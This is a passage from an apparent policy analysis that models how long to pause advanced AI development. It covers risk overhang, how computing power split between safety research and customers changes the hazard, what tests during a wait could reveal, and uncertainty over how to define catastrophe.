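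The model also assumes that risk falls smoothly during the wait and that there is no overhang, meaning a jump in risk when development resumes. At a permanence risk of 1 per cent, a jump of about five percentage points would cancel the whole benefit of waiting.

The state hazard of existing AI also belongs in *h*, but it isn't constant, as Gan's 18-month scenario shows. If a pause moves research computing power into safety work, researchers learn 2.16 times as fast as usual, and an extra month of pause reduces the total hazard until month 16.7. If companies instead use all their computing power to serve customers, safety researchers learn half as fast as usual, and an extra month helps only until month 14.8.

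The calculation also omits what people could learn about the risk while waiting, so it understates the value of waiting. Suppose the starting risk is equally likely to be zero or 40 per cent, an average of 20 per cent, and a year of tests would show which it is. With a permanence risk of 1 per cent, people could launch after a year in the safe case and wait about 14 and a half years in the dangerous one. They would keep 89 per cent of the future's expected value, compared with 84 per cent if they learned nothing and waited eight years. Real tests would be much less reliable, so the gain would be smaller.

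The model requires people to choose a definition of catastrophe, and many will be unsure which to choose. Someone torn equally between the two might count a permanent ban as half as bad as extinction. At a permanence risk of 1 per cent, that person should wait about 14 and a half years instead of eight. But this assumes that a loss on one moral view can be weighed against a loss on another, which philosophers dispute. Someone who instead launched only when both views allowed it would never launch if there were no other risk of extinction.
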